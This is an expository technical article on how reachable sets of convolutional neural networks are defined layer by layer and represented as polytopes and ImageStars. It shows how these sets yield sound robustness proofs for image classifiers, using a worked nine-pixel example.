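# Reachable sets of convolutional neural networks: the layer-by-layer definition and how it supports robustness proofs

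## Background: image classifiers, small perturbations and what a robustness proof must show

The reachable set of a convolutional neural network is the set of all outputs the network can produce from a given set of input images. It is mainly used to prove robustness, meaning that no change of a specified kind to an image, such as slightly darkening some pixels, will alter the label the network assigns. In *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020) defined the reachable set one layer at a time and used it on classifiers as large as VGG16 and VGG19, which sort photographs into a thousand classes.

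### A classifier as a chain of layers

To a computer an image is an array of numbers. A grey image has one number per pixel; a colour image has three grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue. A classifier turns this array into a list of scores, one for each class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. The computation is a chain of functions,

$$f = L_n \circ \dots \circ L_2 \circ L_1,$$

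where each function $L_i$ is a layer and the output of one layer is the input of the next. Five kinds of layer matter here.

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. For a filter with $F \times F$ weights $w$ per channel and bias $b$, the output at row $i$ and column $j$ is

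$$y(i,j) = b + \sum_{c}\sum_{m=1}^{F}\sum_{n=1}^{F} w(m,n,c)\; x\big(S(i-1)+m,\; S(j-1)+n,\; c\big),$$

where $c$ runs over the channels and the stride $S$ is the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. Padding adds a border of $P$ zeros around the image beforehand. A square image of side $H$ then gives an output of side $\lfloor (H+2P-F)/S \rfloor + 1$, a relation that Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, derive by counting the positions the filter can take. A layer with several filters produces one output channel from each.

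Pooling layers shrink the array. They slide a window of $K_h \times K_w$ pixels over each channel and keep one number per position, either the average or the maximum:

$$y_{\text{avg}}(i,j,c) = \frac{1}{K_h K_w}\sum_{m=1}^{K_h}\sum_{n=1}^{K_w} x\big(S(i-1)+m,\; S(j-1)+n,\; c\big),$$

$$y_{\text{max}}(i,j,c) = \max_{1\le m\le K_h,\; 1\le n\le K_w} x\big(S(i-1)+m,\; S(j-1)+n,\; c\big).$$

These are the formulas on the *Conv2d*, *AvgPool2d* and *MaxPool2d* pages of the manual for PyTorch, a widely used software library, except that row and column numbers here start at one instead of zero.

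A ReLU (rectified linear unit) layer applies $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$ to each number, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A fully connected layer writes the array as a single vector $x$ and computes $y = Wx + b$, where $W$ is a weight matrix and $b$ is a bias vector. Many classifiers end with softmax, which converts the scores into probabilities. Softmax never changes which score is highest, so Tran and colleagues leave it out of the analysis.

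A network small enough to work by hand will serve as the running example. It has one filter and three classes, and its input is a grey image of nine pixels:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 & 0\\ 1 & 2 & 3\\ 2 & 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = -1, \qquad S = 1, \qquad P = 0.$$

With the filter over the top-left corner, the convolution gives $3\cdot 1 + 2\cdot 0 + 1\cdot(-1) + 2\cdot 1 - 1 = 3$. The other three positions work the same way, and ReLU then removes the one negative value:

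$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Max pooling with a window one pixel high and two wide keeps the larger number in each row, which leaves $p = (3, 1)$. (Average pooling would have left $2.5$ and $0.5$.) The fully connected layer computes the three scores

$$s_1 = p_1, \qquad s_2 = p_2 + 0.75, \qquad s_3 = 4 - p_1,$$

which come to $3$, $1.75$ and $1$. The network puts $X$ in class 1.

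Dumoulin and Visin write a convolution as multiplication by a matrix whose entries are mostly zero. Convolution is therefore an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), as are average pooling and the fully connected layer. ReLU and max pooling are only piecewise affine. As long as the same ReLU inputs stay positive and the same pixel is the largest in each max-pooling window, the whole network behaves as a single affine map. For images close enough to $X$, the first score of the small network is the top-left pixel, minus the pixel below it, plus the centre pixel, minus one.

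### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network mislabel an image it had classified correctly by changing the pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice. They called the altered images adversarial examples, and constructed one for every image they tried on every network they studied. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, whereas a classifier still got 51% of the digits right when random noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made them barely legible. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the weakness to networks' largely linear response to their inputs. A score sums contributions from thousands of pixels, so thousands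 of tiny changes can add up to a large one if they all move the score in the same direction.

Adversarial examples probably do not come from training alone. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that convolutional networks with random weights also have them. If an image consists of $d$ numbers, most of them not close to zero, the distance to an adversarial example is on the order of the image's length as a vector divided by $\sqrt{d}$, and a single step of gradient descent can reach one. Their theorem covers smooth activation functions but not ReLU, though they conjecture that similar ideas would work for it.

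The usual defence is adversarial training, which mixes adversarial examples into the training data. It helps considerably but does not solve the problem. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 hardened models. The most robust one it lists for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has an accuracy of 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.28% when an attacker may shift each pixel value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, the accuracy of a hardened version of the convolutional network ConvNeXt-L falls from 78.8% to 60.1% when the attacker may shift each value by up to 4 steps (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*).

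Accuracy under attack can overstate a network's robustness. An attack is a heuristic search, and it can miss adversarial examples that exist, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. Some of the images that ConvNeXt-L still classifies correctly under attack may be safe, while others may have adversarial examples that the attack didn't find.

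### Local robustness, and why testing cannot prove it

Take an image $x_0$ with label $y_0$, and a set $\mathcal{I}$ of images that contains $x_0$. The network is locally robust on $\mathcal{I}$ if it gives every image in the set that same label:

$$f_{y_0}(x) > f_j(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{I} \text{ and every class } j \neq y_0.$$

The inequality is strict, so a tie counts as a failure. The difference $f_{y_0}(x) - f_j(x)$ is the margin over the rival class $j$. Kaulen and colleagues restate the problem as finding the smallest margin over all images in the set and all rivals, then checking whether it is positive. The most common choice of $\mathcal{I}$ lets every pixel value move independently by at most $\varepsilon$. The property is local because it concerns only the surroundings of one image.

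In the running example, the centre pixel $u$ can take any value from 1 to 3 and the bottom-right pixel $v$ any value from 0 to 2, while the other seven pixels keep their values in $X$. Robustness on this set of images means that they all belong to class 1.

Testing a sample of these images would not settle this, because it can miss misclassified ones. Suppose the constant in the third score were 5.5 instead of 4, and test the nine images in which $u$ is 1, 2 or 3 and $v$ is 0, 1 or 2. These include the original image and all the extreme cases, and the network puts all nine in class 1. But at $u = 1.5$ the top row after the convolution is $(2.5, 2.5)$, so $p_1 = 2.5$. The first score is then $2.5$ and the third is $5.5 - 2.5 = 3$, so the network chooses class 3. The same happens for every value of $u$ strictly between 1.25 and 1.75, whatever the value of $v$, and none of the nine tests falls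 in that range.

More tests would have found this strip, but no number of tests rules out a thinner one between the images tested. A single failure can therefore disprove robustness, but passing tests cannot prove it. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, starts from this point, noting that the input space is effectively infinite, so checking every input is not feasible. Exhaustive testing remains infeasible even for stored images, which form a finite set because each pixel has only 256 levels. If each of the 784 pixels in a small picture of a digit may go up one level, go down one level or stay the same, there are $3^{784}$ pictures to test, a number with 375 digits.

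The alternative is to work with the whole set $\mathcal{I}$ at once. Its reachable set contains every list of scores that the network can produce from images in $\mathcal{I}$. If class $y_0$ has the highest score in every list, then the network assigns $y_0$ to every image in $\mathcal{I}$. Checking this requires finite descriptions of both the infinite set of images and the infinite set of outputs.

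### Half-spaces, polytopes and linear programs

Linear inequalities provide one. A half-space is the set of all points that satisfy a single inequality

$$a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 + \dots + a_kx_k \le d.$$

In the plane this is everything on one side of a straight line, including the line. A polytope is the set of points that finitely many half-spaces have in common; here it is always bounded, meaning that it does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Triangles, squares and cubes are polytopes. So is the set of images in the running example, which, drawn with $u$ and $v$ as coordinates, is the square

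$$1 \le u \le 3, \qquad 0 \le v \le 2.$$

Describing this set of nine-pixel images takes 18 inequalities, two for each pixel. A pixel fixed at 3 also needs two, one requiring it to be at most 3 and the other at least 3.

Intersecting a polytope with another half-space gives a polytope and adds one inequality to the description. For example, the requirement $u + v \ge 2$ cuts a triangle off one corner of the square and leaves a pentagon. A list of inequalities can also be much shorter than a list of corners. If 784 pixels may each vary between two bounds, the set has $2^{784}$ corners but needs only 1,568 inequalities.

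A linear program (LP) is the problem of maximising or minimising a linear function subject to linear inequalities, which define a polytope. In the running example, the convolution's bottom-right output is $u + v - 2$. Its minimum over the square is $-1$, at $u = 1$ and $v = 0$, and its maximum is $3$, at the opposite corner. Solving these two linear programs shows that the ReLU layer's input at that position can be negative or positive. The best value always occurs at some corner, but standard solvers find it without listing the corners, so the method remains usable with thousands of variables.

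We can also use linear programs to answer the question about labels. Class 1 scores higher than classes 2 and 3 when two linear inequalities hold, $s_1 > s_2$ and $s_1 > s_3$. When the input set is a polytope and the only non-affine layers are ReLU layers, the exact reachable set is a union of polytopes. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020) explains that a few linear programs can then test whether that union lies inside the region of acceptable outputs.

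### Sound and complete methods

A verification method can return "robust", "not robust" or "unknown". It is sound if every "robust" it returns is true. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it never returns "unknown" and every "not robust" it returns is true. These definitions paraphrase those of Liu and colleagues, though usage in the field varies.

A method can easily be complete without being sound, or sound without being complete. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) observe in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a program that searches for adversarial examples and reports "robust" whenever it finds none is complete, since it never fails to recognise a robust case, but is not sound. A method that computes an over-approximation, a set that contains the reachable set and possibly some points the network never outputs, is sound but not complete. If the right class wins everywhere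 in the larger set, it also wins everywhere in the reachable set, so a "robust" answer can be trusted. If it loses somewhere, the network may never output the point where it loses, so the method has to answer "unknown". In *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues make the same distinction for fully connected networks, where their exact analysis is sound and complete and their over-approximate analysis is only sound.

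Soundness is essential to a safety proof, and the scoring of the annual competition for verification tools reflects this. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical task as a network, an image, a bound $\varepsilon$ and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets none for answering "unknown" or running out of time, and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

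Completeness is also desirable, but it takes a lot of computation. Deciding even simple properties of a ReLU network is NP-complete, and the worst-case running time of every known method grows exponentially with the size of the network. Complete methods have become much faster, but Kaulen and colleagues note that hard cases often remain infeasible with a reasonable amount of computation.

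## The definition: one set per layer

A network's scores depend on its input through a long formula with many maxima, which makes it hard to work out all the possible scores in one step. A single layer is much simpler, so Tran and colleagues (2020) build the reachable set layer by layer, computing each layer's set from the previous one.

### Definition 1

Let the network have layers $L_1, \dots, L_n$, and let $\mathcal{I}$ be a linear input set, meaning a polytope of images. Tran and colleagues define

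$$R_1 = \{\,L_1(x) : x \in \mathcal{I}\,\}, \qquad R_i = \{\,L_i(y) : y \in R_{i-1}\,\} \quad \text{for } i = 2, \dots, n,$$

and the reachable set of the network is $R_n$. In words, apply the first layer to every image in $\mathcal{I}$ and collect the results, then apply the second layer to everything in that collection, and continue to the last layer. Each $L_i$ is a single operation, so a convolution followed by a ReLU counts as two layers.

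Tran and colleagues write out the recursion line by line, but the last line has a misprint in both versions of their paper. The preprint applies $L_3$ to the elements of $R_{n-1}$, which is right only for a network with three layers. The published version applies $L_{n-1}$, which would use the second-to-last layer twice and never use the last layer. The correct function is $L_n$. The algorithm in the same paper confirms this, since it goes through layers 1 to $n$ and applies each one to the previous layer's output set.

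In the running example, the centre pixel $u$ ranges from 1 to 3 and the bottom-right pixel $v$ from 0 to 2. Substituting them into the four layers gives

$$R_1 = \left\{\begin{pmatrix} 1+u & 4-u\\ -1 & u+v-2\end{pmatrix}\right\}, \qquad R_2 = \left\{\begin{pmatrix} 1+u & 4-u\\ 0 & \max(0,\,u+v-2)\end{pmatrix}\right\},$$

$$R_3 = \big\{\big(\max(1+u,\,4-u),\ \max(0,\,u+v-2)\big)\big\}, \qquad R_4 = \big\{(p_1,\ p_2+0.75,\ 4-p_1) : (p_1,p_2) \in R_3\big\},$$

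where $u$ and $v$ take all their allowed values in the first three sets. The original image has $u = 2$ and $v = 1$, and it contributes the scores $(3,\ 1.75,\ 1)$ to $R_4$. The formulas for $R_2$ and $R_3$ still contain maxima, which a linear program cannot handle directly. Most of the work in computing a reachable set consists of replacing them with linear inequalities.

### How the definition developed

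Before reachability analysis was applied to neural networks, engineers were already using it on software to find out whether a program can get from its starting states into a bad one, such as two processes using the same resource at once. *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (2017) applies it to networks to determine whether any input in one set can produce an output in another. It writes the network as a system of constraints and checks whether they can all hold together, without constructing the set of outputs.

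Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, set out to compute the whole set. They studied fully connected networks, and defined the reachable set in one step as

$$\mathcal{Y} = \{\,F(x) : x \in \mathcal{X}\,\}, \qquad F = f_L \circ \dots \circ f_1.$$

Layers came in only when they computed it. At each layer they applied the weights and biases, then divided the resulting set according to which coordinates were positive. Within one such sign pattern, ReLU simply sets certain coordinates to zero, which is an affine map. A layer with $n$ neurons has $2^n$ sign patterns, and its output set is the union of the pieces they produce. (Readers who want to implement this should note that the paper's final formula for mixed patterns leaves out the step that sets the negative coordinates to zero, although an earlier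 line of the derivation includes it.)

Two papers from 2019 moved closer to the present form. Tran, Musau and colleagues, in *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, worked through each layer one neuron at a time and observed that the order of the neurons affects the intermediate sets but not the final one. They stated in passing that the last layer's set is the network's set. In *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Tran and colleagues made the recursion itself the definition. Each of their layers combines an affine map with a ReLU:

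$$R_k = \{\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_k\,y + b_k) : y \in R_{k-1}\,\}.$$

The version for convolutional networks replaces this fixed formula with an arbitrary function $L_i$, and its sets contain images with rows, columns and channels instead of vectors. The general $L_i$ is the more useful change, because the same definition covers a new kind of layer once there is a way to compute that layer's output set. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of the group's software, NNV, which still works layer by layer and also handles three-dimensional convolutions for video and layers that operate on graphs. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 verification competition, the NNV team chose between exact and over-approximate sets according to the size and complexity of the benchmark.

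The definition doesn't specify how a computer stores the sets. *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) treats each layer as an operation that turns one set into another, and applies these operations in turn to the input set. It stores a polytope as a list of its corners and a record of which corners lie on which edges, which edges lie on which faces, and so on in higher dimensions. An affine layer moves the corners and leaves the record unchanged.

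### Exact steps give the exact set

The one-step definition of Xiang and colleagues applies the whole network to each input, whereas the recursion uses only the set from the previous layer. The two nevertheless give the same result. To prove it, write $F_i = L_i \circ \dots \circ L_1$ for the first $i$ layers taken together. The claim is that

$$R_i = \{\,F_i(x) : x \in \mathcal{I}\,\} \quad \text{for every } i.$$

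For $i = 1$ this is the first line of Definition 1. Suppose it holds for $i-1$. A point $y$ belongs to $R_i$ exactly when $y = L_i(z)$ for some $z$ in $R_{i-1}$. By assumption, $z$ belongs to $R_{i-1}$ exactly when $z = F_{i-1}(x)$ for some $x$ in $\mathcal{I}$. So $y$ belongs to $R_i$ exactly when $y = L_i(F_{i-1}(x)) = F_i(x)$ for some $x$ in $\mathcal{I}$, which is the claim for $i$. When $i = n$, the set $R_n$ is therefore the set of all outputs $f(x)$ with $x$ in $\mathcal{I}$.

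Computing the sets layer by layer therefore gives exactly the set of possible outputs, as long as each step is exact. Every point of $R_n$ is the output for at least one image in $\mathcal{I}$, so if another class has the highest score at some point of $R_n$, a real adversarial example exists. The proof assumes only that each layer is a function, so it also holds for networks with smooth activation functions, although their reachable sets are harder to compute.

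### Larger steps give a larger set

Exact steps can be expensive, and many methods replace the exact set with a larger one that is easier to describe. Let $\hat R_0 = R_0 = \mathcal{I}$, and suppose that every step returns a set $\hat R_i$ with

$$\hat R_i \supseteq \{\,L_i(y) : y \in \hat R_{i-1}\,\}.$$

Then $\hat R_i \supseteq R_i$ for every $i$. This is true for $i = 0$, where the two sets are equal. Suppose it is true for $i-1$, and take any $y$ in $R_i$. Then $y = L_i(z)$ for some $z$ in $R_{i-1}$. Since $R_{i-1}$ lies inside $\hat R_{i-1}$, $z$ is also in $\hat R_{i-1}$, so $\hat R_i$ contains $L_i(z) = y$.

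Over-approximation is therefore sound, because the approximate set contains every output the network can produce. It may also contain outputs the network never produces. The proof doesn't limit how many of these false outputs accumulate, and there can be many even in a tiny network. Tran, Musau and colleagues give an example with two inputs between 0 and 2, three hidden neurons and two outputs. They enclose the hidden layer's set in a box whose sides are the exact ranges of the neurons. The first output then appears to range from 0 to 2.5, but its true range is 0 to 0.5. This output is largest when the third hidden value is high and the first is low. The third reaches its maximum when both inputs are 2, and the first reaches its minimum when the first input is 0. No input meets both conditions, but the box still contains a point that combines that maximum and minimum.

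A method can also enlarge the set by simplifying the network. In *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, Zhang and Xu first rewrite the convolution and pooling layers as fully connected ones, then delete neurons that have little influence on the next layer. To compensate, they add to the next layer's bias an interval that covers everything the deleted neurons could have contributed. They prove that the resulting set contains the exact one, and that the two are equal when both of the method's tolerances are zero.

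The same induction works with the inclusions reversed, so if every step returns a subset, the final set is a subset of $R_n$. The fast method of Yang and colleagues, which follows only selected neurons in each layer, computes such a subset. Any misclassification it finds is real, so it is useful for finding adversarial examples, but it cannot prove robustness because it may miss misclassified outputs. If some steps enlarge the set and others reduce it, the final set may contain outputs the network cannot produce and lack ones it can, so it can neither prove robustness nor confirm a misclassification.

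### Linear inputs, nonlinear networks

In the term "linear input set", "linear" describes the inequalities and not the network. The set has the form

$$\mathcal{I} = \{\,x : Ax \le b\,\},$$

where each row of $A$, with the matching entry of $b$, gives one inequality. The network can be as nonlinear on this set as anywhere else.

One inequality can involve many pixels, so a set can let each pixel darken by up to 10 levels while limiting the total darkening over the whole picture to 100. Tran and colleagues say this flexibility distinguishes their method from an earlier one that limits how many pixels may change. A limit on that number does not define a polytope. If any one pixel may change, averaging two such images usually gives an image with two changed pixels, which lies outside the set. The set is a union of polytopes, one for each pixel, and a method can process them one at a time. Xiang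 and colleagues allow such unions as input sets.

The images within a given Euclidean distance of $x_0$ form a ball, whose curved boundary no finite list of linear inequalities can describe exactly. A proof can instead start from a polytope that encloses the ball. The final set then includes the network's output for every image in the ball, so if the network is robust on the polytope, it is also robust on the ball.

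Neither induction proof needs the input set to be linear. The assumption matters for computation, because polytopes remain manageable when the layers are piecewise affine. For such a layer, linear inequalities divide the input space into finitely many regions $Q_1, \dots, Q_m$, and on region $Q_k$ the layer is an affine map $y \mapsto A_k y + b_k$. A polytope $P$ therefore becomes

$$L(P) = \bigcup_{k=1}^{m} \{\,A_k y + b_k : y \in P \cap Q_k\,\}.$$

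Each $P \cap Q_k$ is a polytope, since it only adds inequalities to those of $P$, and an affine map turns a polytope into a polytope. So the layer maps a polytope, or a finite union of polytopes, to a finite union of polytopes. By induction, every $R_i$ is a finite union of polytopes. Xiang and colleagues proved this for fully connected ReLU networks, and the argument extends to max pooling, where each region corresponds to one choice of the largest pixel in every window.

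The number of polytopes is finite but can be enormous. Xiang and colleagues bound it by multiplying together the number of possible sign patterns in each layer. Their test network has seven hidden layers of seven neurons, so the bound for a single input polytope is $2^{49}$, or about 560 trillion. Most sign patterns never occur for a given input set, so the real number is usually far smaller. Tran, Musau and colleagues needed only tens to hundreds of polytopes for the exact reachable sets of ACAS Xu, a family of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions.

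### Why one polytope is not enough

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Every polytope is convex, but a union of polytopes may not be, and a single ReLU layer can turn a convex set into a non-convex one.

Take a layer with two values, and let its input set be the segment from $(-1, 1)$ to $(1, -1)$. The points of this segment are $(t, -t)$ for $-1 \le t \le 1$. ReLU acts on them as follows:

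$$(t, -t) \;\longmapsto\; \begin{cases} (0, -t) & \text{if } t \le 0,\\ (t, 0) & \text{if } t \ge 0.\end{cases}$$

The first half of the segment becomes a vertical line from $(0, 1)$ to the origin, and the second half becomes a horizontal line from the origin to $(1, 0)$. Together they form an L that contains the points $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$ but not their midpoint $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$.

No single polytope equals this L, so an exact method has to store the two lines separately. A method that keeps only one polytope has to include at least the whole triangle between them, which can make a proof fail. Suppose that the network makes a mistake only when both values exceed 0.4. This never happens on the L, so the exact set proves that the network is safe. The triangle can't prove this because it contains $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$.

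### Skip connections

The set $R_i$ contains the possible outputs of layer $i$ but does not record which image produces which output. In the running example, the original image, with $u = 2$ and $v = 1$, and the image with $u = 1$ and $v = 2$ both give the pooled values $(3, 1)$, so they appear in $R_3$ as a single point. This is not a problem when the next layer uses only the pooled values, but it is when a layer uses two earlier results that must come from the same image.

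Networks with skip connections have such layers. A skip connection adds the input of one layer to the output of a later one, and residual networks, a widely used family of image classifiers, contain many of them. Definition 1 as it stands does not cover these networks, because $L_i$ receives only the output of layer $i-1$. *NNV* (2020), which presented an early version of the software, therefore limits its ImageStar algorithms to serial networks.

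Computing a set for each branch and adding the two sets does not solve the problem. Suppose $x$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, one branch passes on $x$, the other computes $-x$, and the network adds the results. The sum is always 0, but each branch has the reachable set $[-1, 1]$, and adding every number in one set to every number in the other gives $[-2, 2]$. This is a sound but very poor over-approximation of the single point 0. The same loss of precision occurs in more typical blocks. The sum $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and so lies between 0 and 1, whereas adding the separate sets $[-1, 1]$ and $[0, 1]$ gives $[-1, 2]$.

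One remedy is to keep each output together with its input. Alongside the reachable set, Zhang and Xu define the graph set

$$G_f(\mathcal{I}) = \{\,(x, f(x)) : x \in \mathcal{I}\,\}.$$

For the branch that computes $-x$, the graph set is the segment from $(-1, 1)$ to $(1, -1)$, where the coordinates of every point add up to 0. Dropping $x$ from every pair gives the ordinary reachable set.

The same recursion can produce graph sets if we start with the pairs $(x, x)$ for $x$ in $\mathcal{I}$ and replace each layer $L_i$ by the map $(x, y) \mapsto (x, L_i(y))$. These enlarged layers are still functions, so both induction proofs apply to them. A skip connection that adds the original input is then one more affine layer, $(x, y) \mapsto x + y$. However, the graph sets lie in a larger space. In the running example, a point of the graph set consists of twelve numbers (nine pixels and three scores),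 while a point of $R_4$ has three.

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) extends the use of such joint sets beyond image classifiers. It uses sets of paired states for recurrent networks, which feed their state back into themselves at every time step. The complexity of its exact sets grows in proportion to the number of ReLU inputs, across all time steps, that can be either negative or positive.

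Some tools accept only ordinary chains of ReLU layers, where a plain copy of $x$ would lose its negative values. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) gets around this by carrying $x$ forward as two non-negative numbers and using the identity

$$x = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

This turns a network with a skip connection into an equivalent one without it. The copy is exact if the analysis treats those two ReLUs exactly. If the analysis encloses each ReLU separately, it can lose the constraint that their difference is $x$.

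Another remedy is to describe all the quantities with the same variables. The two branches become $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$, with $-1 \le \alpha \le 1$. Adding them gives $\alpha - \alpha = 0$, so no joint set is needed. Star sets allow this because they describe each point as a centre plus weighted generators, and different quantities can share the same weights. *NNV* gives this as the reason star sets stay accurate when a network controls a machine. The machine's state and the network's commands depend on the same variables, so the computation preserves the relation between them. With separate polytopes, the error grows uncontrollably.

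Shared variables also let us trace outputs back to inputs. In the running example, $u$ and $v$ appear in the formulas for all four sets, so any condition on the scores becomes a condition on $u$ and $v$. Tran and colleagues prove the general version for fully connected ReLU networks. If part of the exact output set violates a requirement, the inequalities that define this part also identify every input in the input set that causes the violation, rather than just a single counterexample.

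Tumlin and colleagues extend the idea to networks whose weights are uncertain, for example because of rounding. They represent changes in the weights with separate variables and track these together with the image's variables through the linear layers. The output set then shows the combined effect of changes in the weights and the image.

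## Sets of images, and the layers that transform them exactly

A list of inequalities describes an input set well, but it is awkward to update when a layer multiplies every image by a matrix. Tran and colleagues therefore describe a set as one image plus weighted copies of others, with linear inequalities that limit the weights. For convolution and several other layers, a few ordinary runs of the layer are enough to update this description exactly.

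### Star sets and ImageStars

A star set has a centre $c$, generators $v_1, \dots, v_m$ and a system of linear inequalities $C\alpha \le d$. It is the set

$$\Theta = \Big\{\, c + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i v_i \;:\; C\alpha \le d \,\Big\}.$$

The weights $\alpha = (\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_m)$ are the predicate variables, and the matrix $C$ has one column per variable and one row per inequality. In an ImageStar, the centre and the generators are images with the same number of rows, columns and channels, and the centre is called the anchor image. The most general definition allows any condition on the weights, and Liu and colleagues note that the set may then be non-convex. Tran and colleagues allow only linear inequalities.

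In the running example the centre pixel $u$ lies between 1 and 3 and the bottom-right pixel $v$ between 0 and 2. Writing $u = 2 + \alpha_1$ and $v = 1 + \alpha_2$ turns this set into the ImageStar

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 & 0\\ 1 & 2 & 3\\ 2 & 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \alpha_1 \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \alpha_2 \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad -1 \le \alpha_1 \le 1, \quad -1 \le \alpha_2 \le 1.$$

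The anchor is the original image. The description needs four inequalities instead of 18, because the seven fixed pixels no longer need any.

Star sets come from the verification of large linear systems. *NNV* says they work well there because the response to a sum of inputs is the sum of the responses to each input. The current version of the NNV software builds all its sets on one template, which Tumlin and colleagues define as an anchor, generators and linear inequalities on the weights. This is the definition given above, except that the anchor and generators can be arrays of any shape. Vectors give ordinary star sets, images give ImageStars, and four-dimensional arrays (height, width, channels and frames) give sets of videos. For networks that operate on graphs, the set also includes the list of connections. To support a new kind of data, developers choose the array type and write the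 rules for its layers, but the treatment of the predicate variables stays the same.

### Three operations

Reachability analysis requires three operations on a set: applying an affine map, intersecting the set with a half-space, and checking whether it is empty or how far one of its coordinates can vary. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023) state and prove the rules for star sets in general in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation*. Below, $V$ is the matrix whose columns are the generators, so a point of the set is $c + V\alpha$.

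For an affine map $x \mapsto Wx + b$, substitution gives

$$W(c + V\alpha) + b = (Wc + b) + (WV)\alpha.$$

The new set has centre $Wc + b$ and generators $Wv_1, \dots, Wv_m$, and the inequalities on $\alpha$ do not change.

For a half-space $h^{\top}x \le g$, the same substitution turns the condition on $x$ into a condition on $\alpha$:

$$h^{\top}(c + V\alpha) \le g \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad (h^{\top}V)\,\alpha \le g - h^{\top}c.$$

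This adds one row to $C$ and one entry to $d$, and leaves the centre and generators unchanged. In the running example, the requirement $u + v \ge 2$ becomes $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \ge -1$, which cuts the square of images down to a pentagon.

The set is empty exactly when no $\alpha$ satisfies $C\alpha \le d$, and a linear program can decide this. Requiring $u + v \ge 6$, for instance, means $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \ge 3$, which is impossible when both variables are at most 1. Two more linear programs give the exact range of coordinate $i$:

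$$c_i + \min_{C\alpha \le d} V_i\alpha \;\le\; x_i \;\le\; c_i + \max_{C\alpha \le d} V_i\alpha,$$

where $V_i$ is the $i$-th row of $V$. These programs have $m$ variables however many pixels the image has.

Computing a single range takes little computation, but an intermediate array can have millions of pixels, so the NNV software begins with a rough estimate. The estimate uses only the smallest and largest value of each predicate variable and ignores the inequalities that link them. On the pentagon, the estimate for $u + v - 2 = 1 + \alpha_1 + \alpha_2$ runs from $-1$ to $3$, whereas the true range is from $0$ to $3$. The estimate always contains the true range, so if it shows that a value cannot be negative, NNV does not need to solve a linear program for that value.

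### Polytopes, boxes and zonotopes

Star sets and polytopes describe the same sets. A polytope $\{x : Ax \le b\}$ is a star set with the origin as its centre, the unit vectors as its generators and $A\alpha \le b$ as its inequalities. Conversely, a star set with bounded predicate variables is an affine image of a polytope, and so is itself a polytope. The two representations differ in how much computation it takes to work with them.

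Intersections and ranges are about as easy to compute for a list of inequalities as for a star set, but affine maps are hard. If $W$ has an inverse, one can substitute $x = W^{-1}(y - b)$ into the inequalities. Layers often shrink the array, though, and then $W$ has no inverse. The convolution in the running example, for instance, maps nine pixels to four numbers. Finding the inequalities that those four numbers satisfy requires eliminating variables, and the standard procedure pairs every upper bound on a variable with every lower bound on it. Each elimination can turn $k$ inequalities into about $k^2/4$.

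The set of all 784-pixel pictures whose total change from a given picture is at most some $r$ shows how wide the gap can be. In terms of the pixels alone it takes $2^{784}$ inequalities, one for each combination of plus and minus signs in

$$\pm(x_1 - x_{0,1}) \pm (x_2 - x_{0,2}) \pm \dots \pm (x_{784} - x_{0,784}) \le r.$$

A star set can have two non-negative weights per pixel, one for an increase and one for a decrease, with all the weights adding up to at most $r$. This takes 1,568 generators and 1,569 inequalities.

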